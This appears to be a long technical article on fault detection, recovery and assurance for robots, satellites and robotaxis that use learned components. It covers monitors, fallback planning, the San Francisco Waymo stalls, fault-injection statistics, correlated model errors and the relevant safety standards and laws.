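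One way to include that step is to authorise an action only if it is safe in every state consistent with the measurements. For example, if the robot measures 3 m of clear floor with an error of up to 0.5 m, the monitor assumes that only 2.5 m is clear. When the view gets worse, the possible error grows and the robot has to slow down. This extends the switching rule to uncertain perception, but it works only if the stated error is right. A network that misses a worker with high confidence will report a small error. Or's review offers a framework for comparing such checks but does not test a system.

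Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav (2026), in *Glass Box at Orbit*, propose a check for small satellites that run AI models without constant contact with the ground. Before each action, their software tests six conditions: spare power, temperature, collision risk, battery charge, radiation, and the AI model's uncertainty. It approves the action if all six hold, blocks it if a violation is serious, and otherwise flags it and substitutes a safe default.

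In Barma and colleagues' worked example, the satellite is three minutes from entering the Earth's shadow when its AI model requests an analysis of images for wildfires. The solar panels supply 4.20 W and the satellite already uses 3.70 W. The analysis needs another 0.52 W, which would leave a deficit of 0.02 W, but the rule requires 0.5 W to spare. The software flags the request and postpones it by six minutes, which Barma and colleagues describe as after the eclipse. But the satellite would then be only three minutes into the eclipse, which typically lasts about half an hour in a 96-minute orbit.

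A more basic weakness of the battery condition is that it only requires a charge above 20 per cent at the moment of the decision. A satellite that enters the shadow at 21 per cent passes, although its ordinary equipment may drain the battery below the limit before it returns to sunlight. In the terms of Hobbs and colleagues, the condition checks whether the current state is allowed, not whether it is safe. A switching rule would instead check whether the satellite could still get through the eclipse if it ran the analysis first and then shut down everything nonessential.

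Barma and colleagues say their check fills a gap because FDIR reacts only after a fault appears. Many spacecraft monitors do work this way, but Simplex designs have long intervened before a violation. The evidence for Glass Box is limited to analysis and a simulated satellite, and the team leaves measurements on real hardware to later papers.

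## Recovering safety and function

A backup controller can bring the warehouse robot to a halt without a diagnosis, but the robot then stands in an aisle with a box on its arm. Recovery also means getting it back to work, or at least out of the way. The possible actions run from mild to drastic:

| Action | Example in the warehouse robot | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Open the gripper and grasp the box again | The cause is still there |
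| Switch to a spare | Use a second encoder | The spare has the same fault, like a second copy of a network |
| Reconfigure control | Drive with the remaining motors after one fails | The remaining motors are too weak, or the diagnosis names the wrong one |
| Reduce capability | Drive at half speed | The fault is worse than the new limits allow for |
| Ask a human | Send camera images to a remote operator | Nobody answers in time |
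| Stop | Brake and stand still | Standing still is dangerous |

Designers usually prefer the mildest action that works, but if the time to criticality is short, the robot should brake first and try the milder actions once it has stopped.

### Redistributing effort after a motor fails

**Control reconfiguration** changes which motors and sensors a controller uses, and how it uses them. Suppose a larger version of the robot has four driven wheels, with wheels 1 and 2 on the left and wheels 3 and 4 on the right, all 0.3 m from the centre line. Each motor can push with up to 50 N. The total forward force *F* and the turning torque *M* are

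*F* = *f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + *f*₄

*M* = 0.3 × (*f*₃ + *f*₄ − *f*₁ − *f*₂)

To drive straight ahead with 80 N, the healthy robot uses 20 N on each wheel. If motor 1 fails and the commands stay the same, the robot gets only 60 N and a torque of 6 N·m turns it to the left. The software can instead set *f*₁ to zero and solve the equations again for *F* = 80 and *M* = 0. Wheel 2 then has to supply 40 N, and wheels 3 and 4 supply 40 N between them. The usual method, the pseudo-inverse, picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared forces, which puts 20 N on each of wheels 3 and 4.

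After the repair, wheel 2 can supply at most 50 N and the right side has to match it, so the robot's greatest straight-line force falls from 200 N to 100 N. If the robot also brakes with its motors, its deceleration falls from 2 to 1 m/s², and its stopping distance from 2 m/s doubles from 1 m to 2 m. To stop within 1 m again, it must drive no faster than about 1.4 m/s. The monitor that triggers braking must also use the new deceleration, or it will intervene too late.

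This kind of recovery, unlike an emergency stop, depends on a correct diagnosis. If the software wrongly identifies motor 2 as the failed one, it will switch off a healthy motor and send the 40 N command to the dead one. Only the right side will push, and the turning torque will be 12 N·m, twice what it was before the recovery attempt.

Engineers can put the redistribution in a layer between the controller and the motors. A learned policy can then keep commanding "80 N forward, no turn" as long as the remaining motors can deliver it. When they can't, the machine has to give up one function to keep another. In 2014, Mark Mueller and Raffaello D'Andrea showed that a quadcopter can stay in the air after losing a propeller if it gives up control of its heading. It spins continuously but can still fly to a chosen landing spot.

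### Learning to move with a damaged body

Solving for new motor commands requires a model of the damaged machine, which is hard to write down for a walking robot with a broken leg. Antoine Cully and colleagues avoided the problem in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), a well-known experiment with a six-legged robot. Before any damage occurred, they searched in simulation for about 13,000 different ways of walking and stored the expected speed of each. After damage, the robot proceeded as follows:

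1. Try the gait with the highest expected speed and measure the actual speed.
2. Correct the expected speeds of similar gaits accordingly.
3. Repeat until one of the tested gaits is at least 90 per cent as fast as the best that any untested gait promises.

The robot typically found a working gait in less than two minutes, without identifying which leg was damaged or how. But it learned from trials on its real body, and some went badly. A stumble delays a six-legged robot by a few seconds, but a single bad trial could be fatal in an aircraft, where Rueß imagines a robotic copilot relearning to fly in real time after severe damage.

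Another approach moves the trials into simulation. Developers train a walking policy on simulated robots whose motors weaken or fail at random, so that the policy learns to adjust the robot's movements to how the body has recently responded. The real robot then needs no separate trial phase. But developers choose which failures to simulate, so the method again depends on a fault model, and nobody can be sure how the policy will respond to damage outside that model.

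### Retrying and replanning after a failed task

Many failures of a learned policy cause no damage. If the gripper misses a box, the robot can try again, but how much this helps depends on why it missed. Suppose a grasp succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If failures are independent, a second attempt raises the success rate to 96 per cent. If half of the failures instead have a lasting cause, such as a box too slippery to hold, a second attempt raises it only to 89 per cent, and no number of attempts will raise it above 90 per cent. The software should therefore limit the number of retries and then try something different.

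The recovery action depends on the type of failure. *Goal-oriented Communication for Fast and Robust Robotic Fault Detection and Recovery* (Chen, Aijaz and Deng, 2026) distinguishes task-level from motion-level faults. In a task-level fault, each movement may succeed but the result is wrong, for instance because the robot put an object in the wrong bin. The software then has to plan new steps. In a motion-level fault, the robot collides with something or can't reach the object, and it needs a new path for the arm.

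One system describes the scene as a list of objects and the spatial relations between them, and detects faults from changes in those relations. A small language model then proposes recovery motions. When a motion has to be precise, the system first tests and refines it in a simulation that includes only the relevant objects. In tests on simulated robots, this reduced detection and recovery time by up to 82.6 per cent and improved task success by up to 76 per cent, compared with systems built on large general models.

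Success rates vary widely with the task. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier method that tracks key points in the image. Its success rate fell from 68.6 to 46.7 per cent when disturbances moved the object. The prepared routines that RoboMonitor triggered usually worked, but the responses tested in *RESCUE* would probably have rescued only about half of the failed runs. Corrective motions seem to work best when engineers know the common failures in advance and can prepare for them.

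### Why stopping is not always safe

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, argues that no response is safe for every robot. Stopping immediately can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with something. The robot may instead need to transition to a lower-risk state, and the right transition depends on the task.

A drone that cuts its motors at a height of 10 m hits the ground 1.4 seconds later at 14 m/s. A walking humanoid that loses motor power has even less time. A rigid body with its centre of mass 0.9 m above its feet, already leaning by 5 degrees, would tilt past 45 degrees in about 0.9 seconds. It is safer for the robot to kneel or sit down before cutting the power, but this requires working motors, sensors and software when one of them may have failed.

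ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance. Traditional machine safety relies heavily on cutting the power, which doesn't suit these robots because they can fall without it. Until the standard is published, manufacturers have to work out and justify a safe state for each design themselves.

For road vehicles, the usual term for a safe state is **minimal risk condition**. SAE International, an engineering body whose J3016 document defines the levels of automated driving, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The car may stop in its lane or leave the lane first, and neither is always better. A car stopped in its lane can block an ambulance, but leaving the lane was the wrong choice for the Cruise car with a pedestrian underneath it.

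A safe state may also not last. A hovering drone uses up its battery, and even a parked car needs power for its computers. In July 2026, robotaxis idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Designers should therefore state how long a machine can hold its safe state and what it does before that time runs out.

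### Keeping several fallbacks open

A delivery drone may find that its landing pad is on fire. Its cameras and controls work, and it could land there, but it should go somewhere else. A large language model might recognise the danger and choose a better place, but it may take seconds to answer, and by then the drone could have flown past the other landing sites. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system designed to keep those sites within reach while the model responds.

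A fast anomaly detector checks for anything unusual. An object detector lists what the camera shows, and a small language model converts the list into a vector. The software compares this vector with those from earlier normal flights and raises an alarm if even the closest ones are less similar than usual. The two models take about 0.05 seconds on the drone's onboard computer.

Meanwhile, a planner keeps recalculating the drone's normal path along with a path to each available fallback, such as a second landing site. Two conditions link these paths:

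- The normal path and the fallback paths have the same first step, so a normal step never leaves the drone without a fallback.
- The fallback paths stay identical for as long as the language model may need to answer, and only then split.

After an alarm, the drone flies the part that its fallback paths share while a larger language model assesses whether the anomaly is dangerous. The drone then returns to its normal path or follows the fallback that the model selected.

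In practice, the drone usually slows down after an alarm to keep its fallbacks available while it waits for the language model's answer. Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 2 m/s when the detector raises an alarm, and one of the robot's fallbacks is to stop before a doorway 3 m ahead. If the language model takes 1.5 seconds to answer and the robot keeps its speed, it will reach the doorway just as the answer arrives. To still be able to stop before the doorway, it has to slow to about 1.6 m/s immediately (ignoring delays in the brakes). If the answer takes 19 seconds, it has to slow to about 0.1 m/s.

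Sinha and colleagues compared three planners in 500 simulated drone scenarios. With AESOP, which allows for the language model's delay, the drone always reached the fallback the model had chosen. A planner that maintained fallbacks but ignored the delay succeeded in 23 per cent of scenarios, and one that started planning only after it detected a danger succeeded in 15 per cent.

However, the simulations assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds, and the models the team timed from the drone's computer were slower. The table shows results with step-by-step reasoning. The accuracy figures come from a separate test that used written descriptions of unusual situations for an air taxi.

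| Model | Dangerous situations recognised | Harmless situations judged dangerous | Overall accuracy | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 28% | 77% | 3.1 s |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 10% | 90% | 18.9 s |

The mathematical guarantee covers only the drone's motion. If the model answers in time, the drone can reach the fallback the model chose, but that choice may be wrong. GPT-4 missed about one dangerous situation in nine. Both models are now old, and newer ones should be faster and more accurate. The planner will still need an upper limit on the response time and a default action if no answer comes. Sinha and colleagues left that default to later research.

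### Recovery that depends on a remote computer

The GPT models in these tests ran on remote servers. Chen and colleagues note that robots typically lack the computing power for such models and have to send their data elsewhere. They cite planning times of 15.38 seconds with GPT-4 and 2.87 seconds with a much smaller model, while a robot arm can hit something within about 0.2 seconds. Their system reduces the delay by sending a compact description of the scene only after it detects a fault, instead of sending images continuously.

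Remote computing is therefore better for deciding what to do once the robot is in a safe state than for getting it there. The connection can also fail for the same reason as the robot. For example, a power cut in the warehouse could turn off both the lamps that the cameras need and the wireless network that the robot would use to get remote help. The robot should be able to reach and hold its safe state using only its onboard equipment.

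### The San Francisco power cut

Human help, like computing time, can run out. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across the city. Hundreds of Waymo driverless taxis were on the roads.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company's cars handled a power outage. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they occasionally ask a human to confirm that they may go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but confirmation requests spiked, responses were delayed, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. Waymo says it introduced the requests as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages.

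Stopping and requesting help is a sensible response for a single car, but problems arose because one cause made many cars do it at once. Suppose one technician looks after 60 warehouse robots, and each robot needs five minutes of help per eight-hour shift. If the requests are spread out, the technician is busy for five hours and most robots get help fairly quickly. If a lighting failure makes all 60 robots request help at once, the total work is the same, but the last robot waits almost five hours. Staffing for the average number of requests therefore does not prevent long waits when many requests have a common cause.

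Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reported from a city hearing that Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages in the area affected by the December power outage. Each lasted at least two minutes (Wang, 2026). Just over 800 cars entered the area, so each stopped about twice on average. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have confused stoppages with cars.

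SFCTA reported that people had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. Besides causing traffic jams, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The surge in requests that left cars stuck also slowed the hotline that Waymo provides for emergency services to report them. City staff called it 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

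Waymo's main remedy is to give its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. It also told the city that it had introduced a way to prioritise urgent problems. Fewer requests for human help would certainly have helped in December, but Waymo's account gives no figures on how often a human's answer changed what a car did, so it is hard to judge what is lost when the cars ask less often. The remedy is also specific to power cuts. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

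Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University says regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. Outsiders currently lack the data to check whether they could. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey questioned seven companies and none disclosed how often their remote staff intervene.

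A remote helper can also give bad advice, so more staff would not make human help fully reliable. All seven companies claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous instructions, but Senator Markey's office says a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim.

### Recovery across groups of machines

Some of the stuck robotaxis in San Francisco blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that someone may have to free particular cars before others can move, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent.

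Rueß proposes a more general way for machines to recover as a group, in which they agree on software contracts, for example to carry goods from one port to another for a fee. If a ship gets stuck in a canal, the group cancels or renegotiates its contracts so that another ship or a train can take over the delivery. He considers this a generalisation of the FDIR cycle, with a broken contract in place of a fault and a new set of contracts in place of a switch to a spare. The idea could help in a warehouse, where one robot might take over a delivery from another that has stopped. But it requires at least one machine with the capacity to take over, so it doesn't work when something stops the whole fleet. Rueß also lists basic open questions, including how to specify and verify such contracts and how to prove that a machine has broken one.

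### Permission to resume

When a robot has stopped and its fault seems to be fixed, someone or something has to decide whether it may start again. Conventional machine safety separates this decision from the reset. Under ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, releasing the stop button must not restart a machine by itself. It only allows a separate start command to work. For the warehouse robot, reasonable conditions for that command would be:

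- The cause is gone, or the robot no longer relies on the faulty part.
- The robot has passed its tests since the last repair.
- The software has re-established where the robot is and what it is holding.
- The speed and load limits match what the robot can still do.
- Nobody is within reach of its first movements.

The second condition is easy to get wrong, because a later repair can undo an earlier one. SPINE, the repair assistant for two-armed robots, therefore tests again after the latest repair. Ham and colleagues also forbid repairs that pass the checks by switching off a component or suppressing an error message. However, a check that can't run for lack of data counts as inconclusive and doesn't prevent the case from closing. A stricter rule for a robot that works among people would treat a missing result as a failure. SPINE certifies only that a person can operate the robot remotely,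 which Ham and colleagues say does not make it ready to run a learned policy.

Tests after a repair are less informative when the fault is in a neural network. A robot that missed a worker in low sun can pass every test an hour later without being repaired. It can go back to work, but its operator should keep it out of that aisle at that time of day, or limit its speed there, until engineers have retrained the network and tested it on similar scenes.

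Restarting a fleet adds the risk that all the robots will stop again for the same reason. An operator can restart a few first, monitor how often they request help, and then restart the rest in groups small enough for the available staff to handle.

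## Measuring and assuring the whole loop

The checks before a restart show whether one robot can go back to work. Before deploying a thousand robots, engineers also need to know what share of all faults the loop handles and how much evidence supports that figure.

### Multiplying the stages

Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues, in *Fault Management Metrics*, draw on their work for NASA's Space Launch System rocket and give each stage its own measure:

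- **Coverage** is the share of faults that some detector could pick up, at least in theory.
- **Detection effectiveness** is the share of covered faults that actually raise an alarm.
- **Isolation effectiveness** is the share of detected faults that the loop traces to the right place.
- **Decision effectiveness** is the share of correctly isolated faults for which the loop selects the right response.
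- **Response effectiveness** is the share of those responses that work before the time to criticality runs out.

Each share counts only the faults that got through the stage before, so the share of faults handled is the product of all five. (Engineers also use "coverage" more loosely, for the share of faults that a stage or a whole loop handles.)

Suppose the warehouse robot's detectors cover every fault and its software always selects the right response. It detects 95 per cent of faults, isolates 90 per cent of those correctly, and recovers from 90 per cent of the rest:

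0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77

The loop leaves 23 per cent of faults unhandled, although each stage correctly handles at least 90 per cent of the faults that reach it. Of 1,000 faults, the loop misses 50, identifies the wrong part as faulty for 95, and fails to recover from about 86 of the rest. A perfect detector would still leave 19 per cent unhandled.

The result depends on the goal. If the robot only has to stop, isolation drops out of the product. With brakes that work after 99.9 per cent of alarms, about 5 per cent of faults remain unhandled. The robot's figure for safety can therefore be much better than its figure for completing deliveries.

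Multiplying average detection and recovery rates from separate tests can give the wrong answer. Suppose a robot has two equally common types of fault. It always detects the first type but recovers from it only half the time. It detects the second type only half the time but always recovers when it does. Detection and recovery both average 75 per cent, which suggests that the loop handles 56 per cent of faults, but the true figure is 50 per cent. Johnson and colleagues avoid this error by calculating the product for each failure scenario and then weighting the scenarios by probability. For the Space Launch System, they grouped over 16,000 failure modes into about 1,300 scenarios with common effects, then reduced these to just over 100 cases.

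The worked example is a space probe with assumed fault probabilities. A timer restarts the probe's computer if it stops responding. While the probe enters orbit, this mechanism covers 99 per cent of computer failures and detects 95 per cent of those. But the restart takes longer than the probe can go without control, so the response never works. The product of coverage, detection and response success is therefore zero, even though the first two are high.

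The product doesn't include false alarms, because they occur when there is no fault to handle. Johnson and colleagues count them as new failure scenarios that the loop creates, and subtract the harm they cause from the loop's benefit.

### How many faults to inject

To estimate these shares, engineers can create faults on purpose and count how many the loop handles, a method called **fault injection**. If the loop handles a share *c* of all faults, it will handle *n* randomly chosen faults in a row with probability *cⁿ*. To claim at least 99 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence, engineers need enough trials that a loop with only 99 per cent coverage would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

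0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the loop handles at least 99 per cent of faults, engineers must test it on 299 faults without a miss. If it misses one, they need 473 trials in total, with no further misses, to make the same claim. A claim of 99.9 per cent requires 2,995 trials without a miss.

The calculation requires independent trials on faults drawn at random from a defined population. If the 299 trials are variations on ten scenes, they may provide little more evidence than ten trials, and ten successes support a claim of only 74 per cent.

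Repair records can show which faults an encoder develops and how often, but any list of a network's errors will be incomplete. Suppose the engineers' list omits 5 per cent of the errors the robot will encounter, and the loop misses all of them. True coverage could then be 94 per cent, even with 299 successes in 299 tests.

Collecting errors from normal operation requires no list, but takes far longer. If the network misses a person in one encounter out of 10,000, the engineers need about three million encounters to collect 299 misses. People or another sensor must also find those misses. Even then, the result applies only to similar warehouses.

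### Where to inject faults in a learned system

Engineers can insert a fault before, inside or after the network, and each choice tests a different part of the loop:

| Place | Example | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Add glare to the camera image | The network, its monitor and the response | Conditions that the engineers did not think of |
| Inside the network | Flip a bit in a stored weight | Protection against memory faults | Errors that the network learned in training |
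| Output | Delete a person from the list of detected objects for half a second | Whether the rest of the loop stops the robot in time | Monitors that examine the network's input or internal activity |

The last method, deleting a person from the network's output, is useful because testers don't need to know why the network might miss someone. But the deletion leaves the network's internal activity unchanged, so a monitor that checks activation patterns would receive normal data and raise no alarm. The test therefore can't measure how well that monitor detects real misses.

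### Adaptive tests for the Eu:CROPIS satellite

Tests also have to cover the parts of the recovery software that rarely run. In *Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications*, Bloem, Fey and colleagues (2018) automatically generated such tests for Eu:CROPIS, a German Aerospace Center satellite.

The tested software supervises two control units for the satellite's magnetic torquers, coils that turn the satellite by acting against the Earth's magnetic field. Only one unit is active at a time. After a minor error, the software may restart that unit or switch to the other, but after a severe error it must switch. If the second unit also fails, the software puts the satellite into safe mode.

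Bloem and colleagues wrote these rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen "always", "eventually" or "in the next step". Their specification contains six groups of assumptions about the surrounding equipment and 13 groups of guarantees that the software must meet. One guarantee is

G(allowswitch → ¬safemode)

where G means "at every moment". As long as the software may still switch to the backup unit, it must not enter safe mode.

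The specification leaves the programmers some freedom, for instance in when to switch. A fixed sequence of test inputs may therefore send a signal too early for one version of the software and too late for another. An adaptive test chooses each input after observing the software's previous outputs. A test for a safe-mode command that never comes on could work like this:

1. Report a severe error in the active unit until the software switches that unit off.
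2. Wait until the backup unit is running, because a unit without power can't report errors.
3. Report a severe error in the backup unit, and send no reset from the ground.
4. Check for the safe-mode command. The software has already used its one permitted switch, so it has no other valid response.

Bloem and colleagues' tool finds such tests by treating the task as a game. The tester chooses inputs to expose a fault, and the software chooses outputs to hide it within the rules. A winning strategy for the tester exposes the fault in every possible implementation if the test runs long enough. The tool first looks for a strategy that works even if the fault occurs only once. If there is none, it tries faults that recur, then faults that persist from some point on, and finally permanent ones.

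On the real satellite software, the generated tests executed code that random tests had not reached and exposed more of the small bugs the team had planted. This was because they used complicated input sequences that rarely occur by chance.

The guarantee covers simple faults at the software's outputs. A bug that appears only after a particular sequence of events can escape a test, so the team generates several tests for each fault. Requiring that something happen "eventually" is too weak for a robot that has 1 second to brake, so its specification would need deadlines.

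For machines with learned components, the greater limitation is that the software takes the error signals as given. A similar test could show that the warehouse robot always stops after a perception alarm, but not that the alarm goes off when the network misses a worker.

### Common-cause failure

The same gap in knowledge can affect both a network and its monitor. The chance that both miss a worker is the chance that the network misses the worker, multiplied by the chance that the monitor also does given that the network has. Suppose each misses one worker in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss one worker in a million. If the monitor misses half of the workers that the network misses, both miss one in 2,000, which is 500 times as many.

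In a classic study of conventional software, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. As *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts, 27 programmers at two universities worked from the same specification for a missile-defence program without communicating. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million inputs. The programs were very reliable individually, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent.

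People who learned from the same materials tend to misread a problem in the same way, and an ambiguous specification misleads all of them. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* cites work by Les Hatton, who found that separately written versions of a program can still improve reliability even if their failures are correlated. It is a mistake, however, to calculate the benefit as if the failures were independent.

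Programs written by AI models have the same problem. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs that five AI coding agents wrote using 23 models. They found substantial overlap in the programs' failures.

A monitor that compares two outputs raises no alarm when they agree, even if both are wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both answered it wrongly. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

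Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even across different companies and architectures. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer in more than 99.8 per cent of their joint errors. Buying the policy and the monitor from different suppliers therefore does not guarantee diversity.

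Voting doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote didn't always select it.

These tests used language models, and the numbers may be quite different for networks that process camera images. There is less direct evidence from robots, but it also suggests that models tend to make the same errors. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) tested five copies of one robot policy, each trained from a different random start. When the policy failed in familiar conditions, the copies tended to choose the same wrong movement. They disagreed more in unsafe situations than in safe ones only 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.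 *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), by Li, Sarna and Lin, who work for insurers, also found that models' errors were substantially correlated, particularly when the models shared algorithms, training data or a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks).

A robot policy and the vision-language model that monitors it may share all three. Engineers should therefore test the monitor on recorded failures of the policy it will supervise, because its average accuracy on other images is a poor measure of how well it catches errors the two share. These tests also need an independent source of truth. Kim and colleagues found that a language model scores less accurate models too highly because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. For the same reason, a monitor's own judgement is an unreliable way to label the policy's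 failures. A laser scanner or a person with a better view is less likely to share the policy's mistakes.

### What retraining does to a calibrated monitor

Retraining can disable a monitor without any visible fault. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when an image's squared Mahalanobis distance from the training data exceeds 10. A typical image in which the network misses a worker scores 12. If retraining shrinks all the feature deviations by a fifth and the engineers keep the old monitor, the score falls by 36 per cent, to 7.7, and the monitor no longer flags the same miss. The update looks like a success because there are fewer alarms.

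If the features spread out instead, healthy images will cross the limit and the robot will keep stopping. This is a nuisance, but someone will notice.

After a network is retrained, recalibrating its monitor on new healthy runs restores the intended false alarm rate. It doesn't show what share of errors the monitor catches, which may have changed because retraining changes which errors the network makes. Suppose the old network made 100 errors a month, of which the monitor caught 90 and missed 10. Engineers add the flagged images to the training data, and the new network makes only 40 errors a month. But most of the errors that disappeared were ones the monitor could detect. It now catches 28 and misses 12, so the robot is less safe even though its network makes fewer errors.

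Engineers can test a new perception network by replaying recorded images and comparing its outputs with labels. Replay is less useful for testing a new policy, because the policy moves the robot differently and brings it into situations that the recordings don't contain. Engineers therefore need to test the policy in new runs, first in simulation and then on real robots.

If a policy update leaves the encoders, brakes and recovery software unchanged, the tests of those parts remain valid. But if the new policy drives closer to obstacles, the backup will take over more often and therefore fail more often.

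### What standards and laws require

ISO 26262 contains the most concrete numbers for road vehicles. It defines **diagnostic coverage** as the share of a hardware element's failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control. If an encoder has 100 expected failures per billion hours and its checks catch 90 of them, its diagnostic coverage is 90 per cent. The standard rates typical mechanisms as low, medium or high, which correspond to 60, 90 and 99 per cent coverage. In the strictest safety class, the target is for at most 1 per cent of the safety-related hardware's failure rate to come from faults that can directly violate a safety goal and that no mechanism catches.

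These percentages apply to random hardware failures. ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies, sets no comparable percentage.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. Under it, developers set safety requirements for the AI system and its data, and present a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also keep checking that argument after release. The document leaves developers to justify their own numerical targets. It is a publicly available specification, a preliminary document that ISO can later turn into a full standard.

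ISO/IEC TS 22440 is the counterpart for machinery and other industries. It builds on a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which describes ways to use AI in safety functions but imposes no requirements. The specification's three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples, and all were still drafts in 2025.

In November 2025, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published a proposal for trustworthy AI that covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. It took comments until February 2026. EASA's earlier guidance introduced "learning assurance", in which developers document and verify the data, the training and the finished model, because inspecting the code reveals little about a network's behaviour. That guidance also covers monitoring whether inputs stay within the conditions developers designed the system for. It assumes that the model does not change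 after approval.

The EU Machinery Regulation, the most relevant law for the warehouse robot, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to design control systems so that a hardware or software fault does not lead to a hazardous situation. An independent body must assess the conformity of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. That phrase could be read to include or exclude a network whose weights are fixed after training, and the interpretation could decide whether a manufacturer can approve a learned person detector without an independent assessment.

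Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. Developers must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum accuracy. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postpones the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

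As of October 2026, engineers therefore have precise coverage targets for hardware but mostly general duties for the learned parts. To meet a requirement for "appropriate" robustness, they must choose a measure and justify it, which again means deciding which faults to sample.

### How robot foundation models score on fault handling

In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) assessed how ready robotic foundation models are for industry. They compiled 149 criteria and used a language model, GPT-5.1, to check them against the papers on 324 models that can control robot arms or other manipulators. The highest-scoring model, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 18 criteria, or 12 per cent.

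Two of the survey's 11 groups of criteria deal most directly with FDIR. The robustness group includes detecting faults, ranking them by severity, moving to a safe state, and continuing with a degraded sensor. The safety group includes independent safety checks and recovery after a major fault.

| Measure | Robustness and reliability (14 criteria) | Safety and compliance (18 criteria) |
|---|---|---|
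| Models that meet at least one criterion | 17.2% | 3.4% |
| Average share of criteria met, all models | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Average share of criteria met, top 50 models | 9.6% | 1.9% |
| Best model in the group | PaLM-E, 29% | Sirius-Fleet, 22% |

Many papers mention these topics without meeting the criteria. GPT-5.1 found text relevant to real-time safety reactions in 81 per cent of the papers, but rated only one of the 324 models as meeting that criterion.

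The scores reflect only what the papers describe. Researchers may not mention a safety function that their laboratory has, and a manufacturer can add a scanner and a safety circuit outside the model. Some criteria are also very demanding, such as telling a sensor fault from a hazard in the environment and judging how severe it is. Models released since the survey may do better.

Kube and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's judgements with an expert's on three of the papers. GPT-5.1 missed 22.6 per cent of the criteria the expert considered met, so they regard the scores as lower bounds. But it wrongly credited 1.9 per cent of the criteria the expert considered unmet. That error rate is higher than the average score in either group, so if it holds for the other papers, GPT-5.1 may have wrongly credited much of the little fault handling it found.
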